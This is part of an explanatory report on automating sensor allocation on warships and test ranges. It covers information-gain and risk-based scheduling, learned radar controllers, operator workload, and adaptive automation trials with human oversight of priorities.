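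The same article considers a group of ships that track ballistic missiles and may waste radar time by following the same one. A raid develops too quickly for crews to coordinate by hand. The proposed software assigns each new missile to a ship according to the expected benefit and the ship's remaining capacity. It never reassigns a missile, because a change could disrupt an engagement already under way. An early mistake can therefore have serious consequences, and the software has to choose with little information about the missile's type or destination.

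### Allocating by expected information gain

The 2008 design starts from risk. *Sensor management for surveillance and tracking*, a thesis that compares the main approaches, lists three others, based on rules, tasks and information, and found no single approach that was best in every respect. An information-driven system chooses the observation that it expects to reduce uncertainty most, measured by entropy. If a contact could be one of several types with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

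H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The expected information gain from using sensor s is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the observation:

EIG(s) = H(now) − E[H(after using s)].

The average covers every result the sensor might return, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a boat is equally likely to be a fishing boat or a missile boat, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the camera identifies either type correctly 90 per cent of the time. A look is worth 0.53 bits on average. If the crew is already 95 per cent sure that it is a fishing boat, the same look is worth only 0.12 bits. The measure gives a low score to a look that will probably change nothing, so it avoids one problem with the risk-based priority.

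For quantities such as position and speed, the software can use the entropy of a bell-shaped distribution,

H = ½ log₂[(2πe)ⁿ det Σ],

where n is the number of quantities and det Σ describes how widely the estimates are spread. Halving the error in one of them, with the others independent and unchanged, is worth exactly 1 bit. The gain is the same whether the error falls from 2 kilometres to 1 or from 20 metres to 10, although only the improvement from 20 to 10 metres may help someone aim a weapon.

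Bits do not measure importance either, so telling two kinds of fishing boat apart can be worth as many bits as telling a fishing boat from a missile boat. Jaspers (2026), in *Bayes Risk-Based Radar Resource Management for Joint Multi-Target Track Maintenance and Classification*, makes a similar criticism and proposes minimising the expected harm from wrong decisions. The user fills in a table with the harm of each kind of mistake, such as dropping the track of a real target or confusing two classes. The harms M and W in the earlier comparison of consent and exception would be two entries in this table. The software then gives more radar time to the targets where it should reduce the expected harm most.

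Jaspers compared this method with giving every target equal time in seven simulated scenarios, each run 100 times. The method lowered the total expected penalty for mistakes by an average of about 4 to 30 per cent, depending on the scenario. The reduction was largest when mistakes about nearby targets carried a higher penalty, and smallest when confusing two of the classes carried none. In the basic scenario, where all mistakes carried the same penalty, equal time did better in 29 of the 100 runs. The results show that the penalties steer the radar as intended. Equal time is an easy baseline to beat, however, so they do not show that the method outperforms a good conventional scheduler.

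### Planning several looks ahead

Jaspers attributes some of the fluctuations in risk to software that plans only one step ahead. The software sometimes gave nearly all the radar's time to the target with the largest expected immediate benefit, and the other tracks deteriorated.

A one-step rule can also miss an opportunity. Suppose one boat will disappear behind an island in 30 seconds, while another will stay in view in open water. A 20-second look is worth 0.4 bits for the boat near the island and 0.5 bits for the boat in open water. The one-step rule chooses the boat in open water first, which leaves only 10 seconds for the boat near the island, too short for a look. Looking at the boat near the island first would have left time for both, gaining 0.9 bits in total.

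Planning ahead is difficult because the software never sees the true situation, only measurements of it. Engineers describe this as a partially observable decision problem. Newman and DeSena (2013), in *Closed-Loop Collaborative Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Resource Management*, set out its elements: the true state, such as a boat's position and intent; the measurements; the actions, such as turning a radar; and a reward for useful information. The software works from an "information state", its current estimate of the truth, and tries to maximise the expected total

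r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward for the next look, r₁ for the one after it, and so on. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An exact plan would need to cover every possible measurement after every possible action, and there are far too many of these to plan for. Policy rollout is a shortcut in which the software simulates each possible next look, continues with a simple rule for a while, and chooses the look with the best average result. In model predictive control, the software plans a short sequence, carries out the first step and plans again. *Learning-Based Resource Management in Integrated Sensing and Communication Systems* (2025) reports that both methods worked well in earlier simulations for deciding how often and how long a radar should observe each target. But both methods depend on advance knowledge of how noisy the measurements are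 and how sharply targets manoeuvre, so they may perform poorly when conditions change quickly.

### Learning to allocate sensors

In reinforcement learning, a program makes many choices in a simulation and learns to favour those that earn a high reward. Most of the computing happens during this training, so the program can decide quickly in use.

In *Multi-Target Radar Search and Track Using Sequence-Capable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ewers, Cormack and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a reinforcement-learning program to point a simulated fighter radar every 50 milliseconds. Over 100 simulations, they compared these with a radar that pointed at random, one that never moved and one that scanned the sky line by line. The line-by-line scan searched best. It also left less uncertainty about the targets' positions and speeds than two of the learned versions, with an average uncertainty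 score of 574 against 727 and 765. The third version, which had a component designed to pick out the important tracks in a list, scored 391, but its results varied widely from run to run. The choice of network therefore mattered more than the use of learning.

In simulations with up to five targets, *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* compared two learned methods of dividing a radar's time against three others: equal shares, shares in proportion to distance, and an optimiser that solved a new problem at every step. The table gives the average time each method took to establish a track on a new target.

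| Method | Time to establish a track |
|---|---|
| Learned, deciding for all targets together | 6 s |
| Learned, deciding for each target separately | 7.83 s |
| Equal shares | 10.50 s |
| Shares by distance | 14.67 s |
| Optimiser | 20.33 s |

The learned versions could scan more whenever they had few targets to track, while the other three had to keep a fixed split between scanning and tracking. The table therefore mostly shows the advantage of a flexible split, which a simple rule might also provide. The optimiser and the learned versions tracked about equally well, with the optimiser slightly better when it spent only a tenth of its time scanning. The optimiser needs no training but took 5.4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1.9 for the learned program. In the basic test, the targets moved at 0.5 to 2 metres per second, roughly walking pace, so the results are weak evidence of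 how well these methods would track missiles.

*Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Sensor Selection in Maritime Surveillance* (Starodubov, Prabowo and colleagues, 2026) studies a task closer to the patrol ship's. The researchers simulated a marina in Cyprus with three cameras and two laser scanners, and trained a program to choose one of the five every second to follow a small boat. The program was rewarded for the information each look actually gained. Training covered 8,000 routes and took about 8 hours on a workstation. The researchers then compared the program, on 1,000 new routes, with choosing sensors at random, using all five at once, and calculating each sensor's expected information gain.

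Near the marina, the learned program's average error was about 5 metres, and it almost never lost the boat. In the farthest zone, the error was about 25 metres, and the program had lost the boat about 45 per cent of the time. Using all five sensors or calculating the expected gain gave similar results. Random choice had lost the boat more than 60 per cent of the time. Coverage was probably the main limit, because no sensor covered the boat's position for 17.9 per cent of the time in that zone. Calculating the gain was about a metre more accurate in the two nearer zones, but it needed the most arithmetic of the four methods because the software had to simulate a measurement from every sensor before each choice.

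The program also worked in ten modified layouts, with cameras turned by up to 15 degrees and scanners moved by up to 50 metres. These changes added less than 1 metre of error. Larger changes may require retraining. The simulation did not include darkness, which can badly affect ordinary cameras.

The comparison does not include a simple rule such as "use the sensor with the best view of the boat's last known position", though Starodubov and colleagues plan to add one as a baseline. Such a rule could do very well, because the sensors' fields of view overlap only in part of the marina, and in most places at most one sensor is much use. The simulation also contained only one boat, so the program never had to prioritize one boat over another.

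## Deciding whether sensor allocation should stay manual

An allocation method works towards a goal that somebody else has chosen. In *Split-Aperture Phased Array Radar Resource Management for Tracking Tasks* (2025), for example, each task k has a utility, uₖ, between 0 and 1, which expresses how well the radar is doing it. The software maximises the weighted total

Σ ωₖuₖ

within the radar's limits. The mission's requirements enter through the choice of utility functions and weights, ωₖ. The weights add up to 1, so giving more weight to one task always takes some away from others. *QoS based resource management for concurrent operation using MCTS* describes tasks by their quality, which users can interpret more easily than radar settings. In both cases, people still have to decide what the radar's work is for. The argument for manual allocation depends on how often that decision stops fitting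 the situation, and on whether a person would notice.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Estimation uncertainty is doubt that software can express as a number, such as a position that may be wrong by 200 metres or a 30 per cent chance that a contact is a missile boat. The software can calculate which observation would reduce this uncertainty most. Model doubt is doubt about whether the software's assumptions, list of possibilities and goals fit the situation, and the allocation formulas have no term for it.

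Suppose the patrol ship's crew hears that a yacht has sunk nearby and that those aboard escaped in a life raft. The sensor manager still ranks contacts by the danger they pose to the ship, although that is no longer the crew's main concern. It correctly gives a small drifting object a risk of 0.02 and an uncertainty of 0.01, which add up to a priority of 0.03, the lowest of the 34 contacts. At 20 seconds per contact, the camera would reach the raft after 11 minutes, if the software created a task for it at all. Every further radar measurement would confirm that the object is harmless to the ship.

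A model can also leave out a possibility. If the software lists only fishing boats and missile boats, it has to classify an uncrewed boat full of explosives as one or the other. Once it assigns "fishing boat" a probability near 1, it will calculate little benefit from observing the boat again.

Designers can turn some model doubt into estimation uncertainty by adding an "other" type, or by having the software raise an alarm when measurements keep contradicting its predictions. Van Valkenburg-van Haarst and colleagues want classification software to draw the operator's attention to unexpected objects, but they point out that it can do so only if it recognises an object as unknown. An explosive boat that moves like a fishing boat would not trigger the alarm. Wrong goals are even harder to detect automatically, because no measurement contradicts them. For example, radar can correct a wrong estimate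 of a boat's speed, but it cannot show that a life raft matters more than a patrol boat.

People also hold on to wrong models, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. But people have the advantage that they can use information from outside the model and change the goal. This is a good reason to have a person decide what the sensors are for, but a much weaker reason to have that person aim the camera by hand.

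### When a missile test departs from plan

The Reagan Test Range, on Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands, uses radars, cameras and radio receivers to record how missiles, interceptors and satellites behave. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Adding Automation and Decision Support Capabilities at the Reagan Test Site* (2016) explains that operators follow a predefined routine while a test goes to plan. When it doesn't, they have to choose a contingency plan and reallocate the sensors in real time. The best plan is often not obvious, because more or fewer objects may be in flight than expected. An operator under stress may point a radar at a low-priority object and fail to record an important one, and nobody can repeat the observation without another launch.

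The laboratory designed software to take over much of this work:

1. Before the test, a planner specifies what data to collect on each object, with what priority, and when to start and stop. The planner does not choose the sensors.
2. During the test, the software combines the tracks. There may be hundreds, including dozens of the same object.
3. It identifies the objects with the rules of thumb that operators already use, such as the spacing between objects, the shape of a trajectory and the predicted point of impact.
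4. It works out what stage the test has reached and which tasks now apply.
5. It assigns the available sensors to those tasks so as to maximise their expected value.
6. It sends each sensor its task, checks that the sensor is carrying it out, and returns to step 4. A separate module chooses low-level settings, such as the waveform.

Operators can override the software. The display helps them decide when to do so by comparing actual trajectories and object counts with the expected ones and showing how likely the test is to meet its data-collection goals. These comparisons can reveal when the model's assumptions are in doubt. If the planner expected six objects and the radars are tracking nine, some assumption is wrong, even if the nine tracks are precise.

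MIT Lincoln Laboratory's current project page, *Reagan Test Range Automation and Decision Support*, still says that developers are designing the decision-support algorithms. Neither account reports how well the software performs. Defence Blog's *Pentagon upgrades its hypersonic weapon test range* describes a contract of about $149.7 million to modernise the range's infrastructure and instruments until April 2031, but does not mention automated sensor allocation. As of 2026, the project is therefore better evidence for how to divide the work than for how well that division performs.

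### Purposes that nobody has written down

An observation has value only for some purpose, and crews rarely write down their purposes in a form that software can use. Newman and DeSena define the value of information by how much it improves a commander's picture of the situation, but leave open how much a better picture helps the mission. *Operational Value of Information* (Langheim, 2024) describes an earlier attempt by McIntyre to make that connection. McIntyre extracted 91 goals from US Air Force documents and linked them in a network, from "to achieve control of the air" down to "to search for enemy targets". Designers who use this method have to list every goal and decide how much each contributes to the others.

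Langheim instead worked from what pilots need to know. In a joint project with the psychologist Benedikt Petermeier, he asked fighter pilots how accurate their data had to be for nine activities, such as avoiding a threat. Pilots also assigned tasks and priorities to the objects in 24 snapshots of an air mission. Langheim's model, developed at the University of Wuppertal, gives each task a value of

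U = [(1 − b) × N + b × W] × eᵃᴾ,

where N is how far the data meet the pilots' needs, W is how far they meet the pilots' additional wishes, and P is the task's priority. Langheim set b to 0.17, so needs account for 83 per cent of the value. He chose a so that a task with a priority of 100 counts 2.25 times as much as one with a priority of 75. The value of a whole set of sensor data is the sum over all tasks. If one set fully serves a single priority-100 task and another fully serves two priority-75 tasks, the model prefers the first by 2.25 to 2. A third priority-75 task would reverse the choice.

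To test the model, 21 experts chose between pairs of data sets. The model agreed with the majority in 93 per cent of 201 pairs, and in all 112 pairs where at least 18 experts made the same choice. These figures imply that it agreed with the majority in about 84 per cent of the other 89 pairs, where the experts were more divided.

Langheim tuned a and b on the same comparisons he used to test the model, which would normally make the result look too good. The effect was probably small here, because on pairs where at least 16 experts agreed, even the worst settings he tried scored 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.99 for the best. But some of the settings he tried gave priority no effect on a task's value and still scored at least 0.89, so the experiment hardly tests whether the model weighs priorities correctly.

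The study also covers only one type of air-to-air mission and a few German fighter pilots. The model calculates the value of data at a single moment and leaves out the benefit of searching for undetected aircraft and the drawbacks of using the sensors. Most importantly for the question of manual control, somebody has to supply the priorities.

Sensor allocation therefore stays manual partly because of cost. Navies could ask crews how accurate their data must be for familiar tasks and put the answers into software. There is also a reason in principle to involve people, which is that the tasks that matter on a given day depend on what the crew is trying to achieve and may change in the middle of a watch.

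### Facts, broken plans and limits on sensors

Operators often know facts that the computer doesn't have. For example, the harbour master may have told the patrol ship by phone that a regatta will bring 12 sailing boats into the area. At level 5, where the software suggests a track and waits for approval, rejecting all 12 takes 24 seconds at 2 seconds each, and the operator has to repeat this whenever the software suggests them again. If the operator could mark the area and enter "12 sailing boats until 17:00" in 30 seconds, this would save time by the second round.

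When the same kind of fact comes up every week, the designer should build an input for it. If allocation stays manual only because that input is missing, the reason is cost. There is still a principled reason to involve the operator, because nobody can list every relevant fact in advance, and a designer is unlikely to have provided a field for, say, a frightened voice on the radio.

A broken plan does not always justify manual control, because software can often replan faster than people can. If a sensor fails or extra objects appear, the priorities may still be right, and the test-range software can recalculate the assignments. But if an interceptor unexpectedly breaks apart, its debris may become the most valuable thing to record, because engineers will want to know what went wrong. The planner gave the debris no priority, so a person has to supply a new goal. Prepared alternatives can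 help, but van Valkenburg-van Haarst and colleagues note that a crew needs enough of them to cover most situations and few enough to choose the right one in time.

Limits on transmission are easy to write as rules. Transmitting on radar can reveal a ship's position, so a navy may forbid it in some sectors or at certain times. Software can apply such a rule every time, while a busy operator may forget it. The decision to break radar silence is harder to automate because the crew has to weigh what the radar might find against what an enemy might learn. The harm of discovery also depends on the rest of the mission, so a person with the authority to take that risk should decide.

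Sharing sensors with other users raises the same issue. If two ships want one aircraft to look in different places, software can calculate whether the aircraft has time for both. If it does not, someone with authority over both ships has to decide whose need comes first, either at the time or through a rule agreed beforehand.

### Who answers for what was missed

Every allocation leaves something unwatched, and if that turns out to be the threat, a navy will want to know who was responsible. Accountability is a reason in principle to keep a human involved, but it does not require anyone to point the camera by hand. An operator who works through 34 tracks manually may neglect ten of them without deciding to. It makes more sense to hold someone responsible for an order of priority if they chose it, could see its effects and had time to change it. The system should record that order, the tasks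 it dropped and any overrides, so that investigators can tell whether a failure came from the priorities or from how the system assigned the sensors.

### Old interfaces and planning cycles

Some manual work survives because of how organisations built their equipment. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Kwajalein Modernization and Remoting Program Radar Open System Architecture* says that the test range's main radars once had nothing in common, each with its own hardware, spare parts and expert staff. A programme that introduced modular designs in 2002 changed this, and the U.S. Army's *RTS professionals support Air Force Glory Trip* reports that controllers in Huntsville, Alabama, more than 6,500 miles away, now operate all the range's radars. Software cannot allocate sensors it cannot command, so the laboratory regards the new interfaces as key to its automation project. Before the upgrade, the obstacle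 to automation was largely cost.

A planning cycle can also stay in use after the conditions it was designed for have changed. Newman and DeSena wrote in 2013 that the US military traditionally planned intelligence collection by aircraft, satellites and other sensors on a 24-hour cycle. When an urgent target appeared between plans, experienced staff retasked the sensors largely by hand. A single aircraft or satellite typically needed several operators and analysts, and separate organisations ran different types of sensor with no systematic exchange between them. Much of the system dated from the Cold War and worked less well against the fleeting targets of Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

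A daily cycle makes sense for crews and airspace that need a day's notice, but a camera already in the air doesn't need that notice, so keeping it on the cycle is habit. Newman and DeSena's laboratory built a prototype that continually retasked drones and tested it in a simulation of urban warfare in Baghdad. Their article is too old to show how much sensor tasking staff still do by hand in 2026.

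Automation has gone further in the US missile-defence network, which links radars and satellites to several kinds of interceptor. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, found in its report for 2013 that new software could automatically manage several forward-based radars in one region with less operator involvement than the previous version. Human sensor managers could still order a focused search or direct a radar to a position reported by another sensor. The software had controlled two radars in ground tests, but not in a flight test with deployed equipment. Testers also found faults that affected track processing and situation awareness, some of which worsened when more friendly forces were present.

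By June 2019, according to a later DOT&E report, the Missile Defense Agency had delivered a newer version of the network to four US commands. The radar operators' training had improved, but their electronic manuals were still deficient. Space Daily describes a more recent radar test, FTX-26a, which the network directed. The detailed assessments for 2019 are classified, so outsiders cannot judge how well the newer version manages the radars or how often people overrule it. Even so, the network is a strong counterexample to the view that people must allocate several radars by hand.

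### The case for automating

Manual allocation relies on expertise that crews may not have. Van Valkenburg-van Haarst and colleagues observed in 2008 that naval sensors required increasing technical and operational knowledge, while budget cuts were producing smaller crews with shorter education and less training. Ships were also working more often in coastal waters, where traffic is dense and the weather changes quickly, so operators had to adjust their sensors more often. A navy that keeps allocation manual because it values its operators' judgement has to fund the training they need to exercise it well.

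Stress makes the problem worse. A person's judgement is most useful in a non-nominal situation, but that is also when the person is most likely to be overloaded. MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives no figures for how often stressed operators at the test range track the wrong object, so the size of the problem there is unclear.

The number of sensors per person is also rising. Fighter pilots are due to direct uncrewed combat aircraft from their own cockpits. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior US Air Force acquisition officer, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected" (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). It is not clear how many aircraft the Air Force expects each pilot to direct, but proposals have ranged from three to eight. If each aircraft needed one 10-second sensor decision a minute,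 three would occupy half the pilot's time, and eight would need 80 seconds of decisions every minute.

Cropsey's warning is an official's judgement, given without measurements. Cropsey still expects the pilot to be responsible for lethal decisions, but wants those decisions to be simple and intuitive. They can hardly be so if the pilot also has to choose where each drone's camera points.

### The tasks that designers leave over

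Automating everything that software can do and giving the rest to the operator can leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of duties and little support for any of them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control. Designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable, yet they leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator has to monitor the automation, which people do badly for long periods, and take over when it fails, which is when the work is hardest.

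Bainbridge also argued that people who rarely control a process become clumsier at it and slower to recall what they know about it. They develop good strategies only by using them and getting feedback on the results. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from failed automation may have only seconds. The first people to supervise a new automated system may cope well because they used to do the job by hand, but their successors will not have that experience.

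The test-range project automates the tasks with well-defined rules and leaves those that require judgement to people, a division much like the one Bainbridge criticised. The developers avoid part of the criticism by also designing support for the judgement tasks. But if operators allocate sensors only when a test goes wrong, they will get little practice at the task they have to do under the greatest pressure.

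Operators could maintain their skill at allocation by running an ordinary test with the assignment software switched off. The range has already held an exercise that could serve as a model. The U.S. Army's *Professionals at Army's Reagan Test Site support Air Force Glory Trip* describes a missile test for which many of the Huntsville staff travelled to Kwajalein after many years of mostly remote operation. They worked from the control centre there and from individual radar sites, which let them practise for the loss of the Huntsville centre.

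Bainbridge's argument is strongest against a job that consists only of monitoring and handling emergencies. Setting and revising priorities throughout the watch is a better job, and it requires the operator to keep following the situation. But it will not keep the operator skilled at assigning sensors by hand, so that skill needs separate practice.

### Splitting the job into layers

A designer can divide sensor allocation into priorities, task assignment and sensor settings, and test each layer separately. The test-range software already has this structure.

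| Layer | Example on the patrol ship | Test for automating it |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities: what the crew most needs to find out | Look for the life raft before checking fishing boats | Change the mission but not the sensor data. Does the software's ranking still suit the mission? |
| Task assignment: which sensor observes what, and when | The camera inspects the raft while the radar follows a fast boat | Keep the priorities fixed. Does the software serve them at least as well as experienced operators do, even after a sensor fails? |
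| Sensor settings: how the sensor makes the observation | The radar chooses a waveform | Compare predicted with actual accuracy. Do they match, and do the effects of the setting stay within the sensor? |

To test the priorities, the designer replays the busy afternoon twice with identical sensor data. The crew learns about the sunken yacht only in the second run. The software's ranking stays the same because none of its inputs have changed, so it fails the test and the operator has to set the priorities. Instead of ranking 34 tracks by hand, the operator could mark the area where the yacht sank and select "small drifting objects first", and the software would reorder the list.

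The designer can also borrow Langheim's method and ask several operators to choose between pairs of contacts, then compare their choices with the software's. The pairs should be ones that nobody used to tune the software. Where the choices differ, the designer asks the operators why. If they give more weight to speed than the software's formula does, the designer can correct the formula. If they mention a fact or purpose that the formula leaves out, the crew needs a way to change the priorities during the watch.

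For task assignment, the designer checks how often the software and the operators each get the camera to a high-priority contact in time, and how many of the software's picks are pointless. Level 6, where the camera moves unless the operator cancels, saves the operator time only if fewer than one pick in five is pointless. Suppose operators judge 9 of 60 picks (15 per cent) pointless in ordinary traffic and 24 of 60 (40 per cent) pointless during the regatta. If the software also reaches high-priority contacts in time, level 6 is acceptable in ordinary traffic and level 5 is better during the regatta. A single key should let the operator return to level 5 when the picks stop making sense.

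Because the radar takes 20 looks a second, it has to choose its own settings. The designer can check those settings in clear weather and in heavy rain by comparing the radar's measurements with the position a friendly helicopter reports. If the radar's errors are about as large as the software predicted, it passes the first part of the test. Permission to transmit fails the second part because transmitting can give away the ship, so the operator should control both that permission and the priorities. The display also has to show any loss of coverage, such as the one the crew of the USS Gettysburg faced.

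## Measuring workload and shifting tasks when it changes

The patrol ship's camera can work at level 6 in ordinary traffic and at level 5 during a regatta, but someone has to notice when the traffic changes. Similarly, an operator can easily keep up with 9 tracks, but may need the software to take some over when there are 34. To decide when to shift work and how much, a designer needs an estimate of workload, first on paper and later during the watch.

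### How much of the operator's time the work takes

The simplest estimate of workload is the share of available time for which the operator is occupied. A common planning rule is that this share should not exceed 70 to 80 per cent, which leaves time for interruptions and for tasks that take longer than planned. Neerincx (2003), in *Cognitive task load analysis*, traces the rule to a 1992 work by Beevis and presents it as a working assumption, not a measured limit.

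Suppose the patrol ship's operator has to check every track once in 10 minutes, and each check takes 20 seconds.

| Tracks the operator checks | Time needed in every 10 minutes | Share of time occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 min | 30% |
| 19 | 6 min 20 s | 63% |
| 34 | 11 min 20 s | 113% |
| 22, after moving 12 of the 34 to the machine | 7 min 20 s | 73% |

At 113 per cent workload, some tracks go unchecked however hard the operator works. In theory, moving 12 tracks to the machine brings the operator back within the rule.

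However, the average does not show whether checks bunch together. If the 22 checks came due at even intervals, the operator would have about 7 seconds to spare after each one. If eight came due together, the last would wait 2 minutes 20 seconds before the operator started on it, and the checks would still take up 73 per cent of the 10 minutes.

The operator also has to supervise the 12 tracks that the machine now handles. Glancing at each for 3 seconds every 10 minutes brings the operator's workload to 79 per cent. At 5 seconds each it is 83 per cent, and the machine would have to handle 14 tracks instead of 12 to bring it back under 80 per cent.

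Finally, some tracks take longer to check than others. In the busy period, 16 of the 34 behave as if hostile. If those take 30 seconds each and the others take 11, the total workload is still 113 per cent. But it makes sense to give the machine the easy tracks, and moving 12 of those only reduces the operator's workload to 91 per cent.

### Difficulty and switching

Neerincx measures workload using two factors besides time. One is how much thought processing the information takes, from using practised skills, through following rules, to working out something unfamiliar. The other is how often the operator has to switch between tasks with different goals.

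TNO's *System Design & Cognitive Task Load* (2009) gives measurements from the control centres of three Dutch frigates, where crews supervise the ship's machinery and deal with damage. The crews worked through three scenarios designed to differ in load.

| Scenario | Time occupied | Task switches per minute | Average difficulty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 48% | 1.57 | 1.62 |
| Typical | 84% | 0.78 | 2.75 |
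| Extreme | 79% | 2.14 | 2.93 |

Switching was nearly three times as frequent in the extreme scenario as in the typical one, although the extreme scenario would look slightly easier if workload were measured by time alone.

Both extra factors are harder to measure than time. De Greef and Arciszewski estimate difficulty from a track's label, counting unknown or suspect tracks as harder than friendly ones. In 2007 they classed hostile tracks as rule-following work, but in their later chapter they rank hostile tracks among the most demanding, because the crew still has to judge whether each one intends to attack. Labels can also be wrong, and if the operator mistakes a threat for a fishing boat, the estimated difficulty falls.

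A count of switches is ambiguous too. People tend to stay with their current task even when another has higher priority, which Neerincx calls cognitive lock-up. Few switches may therefore mean the watch is calm, or that the operator has fixed on one boat and forgotten the rest.

Designers can estimate all three factors before building the system. For a new frigate's machinery and damage-control system, Neerincx's team imagined about 40 scenarios and analysed two in detail: a galley fire in harbour with a small crew aboard, and severe damage in wartime. They broke each scenario into actions on a timeline, and naval experts estimated how long each action would take. In a separate study in a full-scale frigate simulator, performance fell substantially under the combinations of load that the model marks as dangerous. The exact limits vary with the kind of work, so designers have to find them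 by trial for each new system.

### Measuring workload during a watch

Asking operators how busy they are is the easiest way to measure their workload. This worked in the experiment with 18 students, whose ratings rose as the number of tracks increased from 9 to 19 and then 34.

Ratings worked less well with professionals. De Greef and Arciszewski describe a second experiment, in which four Dutch warfare officers and four of their assistants ran scenarios of about 20 minutes in a realistic simulator. Every 80 seconds they rated their workload from 1 (bored) to 5 (overloaded). Some scenarios involved conventional warfare, and others involved smuggling and a possible terrorist attack. The smuggling scenarios had more ambiguous tracks, and participants left more tracks pending, answered identification signals more slowly and had more signals waiting. Yet their workload ratings did not differ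 significantly between the two kinds of scenario.

According to the researchers, participants kept their workload comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting more risk farther out. One participant said his rating "should have been five for much of the time", because he had not identified every track. Software that relied on the ratings alone would have withheld help from people who needed it.

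The students' scenarios ranged from quiet to overloaded, while all the officers' scenarios were meant to be demanding. Ratings may therefore distinguish a quiet watch from an overloaded one, but not a busy watch from an overloaded one. Asking for ratings also interrupts the work, and an overloaded operator may not answer. The researchers counted a missing rating as a 5.

Software can measure response times without questioning the operator, but they provide little data. De Greef and Arciszewski timed a warfare officer who received 21 signals in one scenario, with more than seven minutes between two of them. During that gap, the software would have had no new data on how well the officer was coping. Response times also depend on the person's job. In the smuggling scenarios, warfare officers left more signals waiting than assistants did, apparently because officers learn to concentrate on threats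 and leave easy tracks to an assistant. Each participant worked alone in the simulator, so nobody else handled those tracks. The difference is tentative because each group had only four people, but it suggests that one threshold will not suit everyone.

Laboratory researchers often measure workload by adding a side task, such as watching a gauge. Poor performance on it suggests that the main task leaves little spare capacity. This method is hard to justify on a ship, where it would give a busy operator more work. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) suggest using minor duties that are already part of the job. On the patrol ship, these could include acknowledging routine radio calls.

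Heart rate, pupil size and brain activity can be used to track workload continuously without interrupting the operator. But they also respond to movement, speech and emotion, and they vary between people. They may also show strain in an operator who is still performing well by working harder. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) are uncertain whether such measures would work in a real control room.

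Because each measure fails in a different way, de Greef and Arciszewski combine several. They estimate demand from the number and type of tracks. They estimate how well the operator is coping from response times and from disagreements between the operator's labels and the software's. Slow responses with 34 tracks probably mean the operator needs help, but with only 9 tracks the cause is more likely to be fatigue or distraction, and taking work away could make the problem worse.

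### What triggers a change, and who decides

Adaptive automation changes the level of automation during operation in response to such estimates or to particular events. According to O'Hara and Higgins, the trigger can be a command from the operator, a change in the operator's performance or physical state, a change in the system, an outside event, or a combination of these.

A system can detect events quickly, and a crew can learn in advance what each one will trigger. But a rule triggered by events doesn't account for whether the operator needs help. It can also shift work either to the automation or back to the operator. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, operators choose between manual, semi-automatic and automatic control of normal operations, but the system returns to manual after an abnormal event such as an emergency shutdown. This makes sense if the automation is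 meant only for normal conditions. On the patrol ship, a similar rule would return all 34 tracks to the operator just as a missile appeared.

Either the software or the operator can decide when to shift tasks. Letting the software decide adds no work for the operator, but the shift may come as a surprise. Operators who make the decision themselves avoid that surprise but have one more decision to make when they have the least time, and some may put it off until they are too busy to make it.

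Experiments give some support to both sides of this comparison. O'Hara and Higgins describe a study by Kidwell and colleagues in which students supervised several uncrewed vehicles. The students performed better and felt more confident when they changed the level of automation themselves than when the software changed it according to their performance, but their workload was higher. In a study by Li and colleagues, students moved a simulated robot arm. Either the student or the software could change the level, and the student could override the software. This shared control generally gave better performance and lower workload than the alternatives, and the students preferred it.

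Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend starting with software that changes the level of automation either by consent, asking permission to take over work, or by exception, announcing that it will take over unless the operator objects. Management by exception suits routine tracks better, because the operator who most needs help is least likely to answer a request. For weapons it would be dangerous, because an operator who missed the announcement would not know that the software had gained the authority to fire.

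### What the trials found

The eight Dutch officers and assistants also worked with an adaptive version of the system, which took over work mainly when their performance suggested they were falling behind. According to *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, this version raised efficiency by 60 per cent overall and by 65 per cent in the more complicated scenarios. De Greef and Arciszewski report that participants' ratings of workload and trust did not change.

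The study's summary does not define efficiency. The simulator logged how many tracks each person handled and how quickly they responded to signals, so the 60 per cent gain probably reflects the speed or quantity of work. It does not show that people made 60 per cent more correct identifications. The study compared the adaptive system with a non-adaptive version. If that version kept automation low throughout, some or all of the gain may have come from having more automation, and a fixed high level might have worked as well.

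Eight participants are enough to detect a large, consistent improvement. If the adaptive version made no difference, the chance of all eight doing better with it would be 1 in 256. The researchers found no negative side effects, but a sample this small can't rule them out. If adaptive automation badly confused one operator in ten, there would still be a 43 per cent chance that none of the eight would be affected. The participants also came from one navy and had only a day to learn the workstation before the trials.

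The wider evidence is encouraging but has similar gaps. O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation generally improves performance but has mixed effects on workload and situation awareness. They point out that several experiments compared it only with manual work, so those experiments cannot show whether adapting the automation helped. Most participants were students using simplified simulations.

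A few experiments made the more useful comparison, between adaptive and fixed automation. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe one in which participants supervised a drone and a ground robot while watching a map for changes. Some had target-identification software throughout. Others received it only if they had noticed fewer than half of the changes so far. Both groups later noticed more changes than people without the software, and the adaptive group noticed the most. Hilburn and colleagues studied military air traffic controllers using a program that advised on descent paths. The program reduced workload, judged by pupil size and heart rate, more when it appeared only in heavy traffic than when it was always on.

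In a simulated air traffic task, Kaber and colleagues found that adaptive automation helped more with gathering information and carrying out actions than with analysis and decisions. This is a reason for the patrol ship to shift camera pointing to the software before shifting identification.

### Late help and repeated switching

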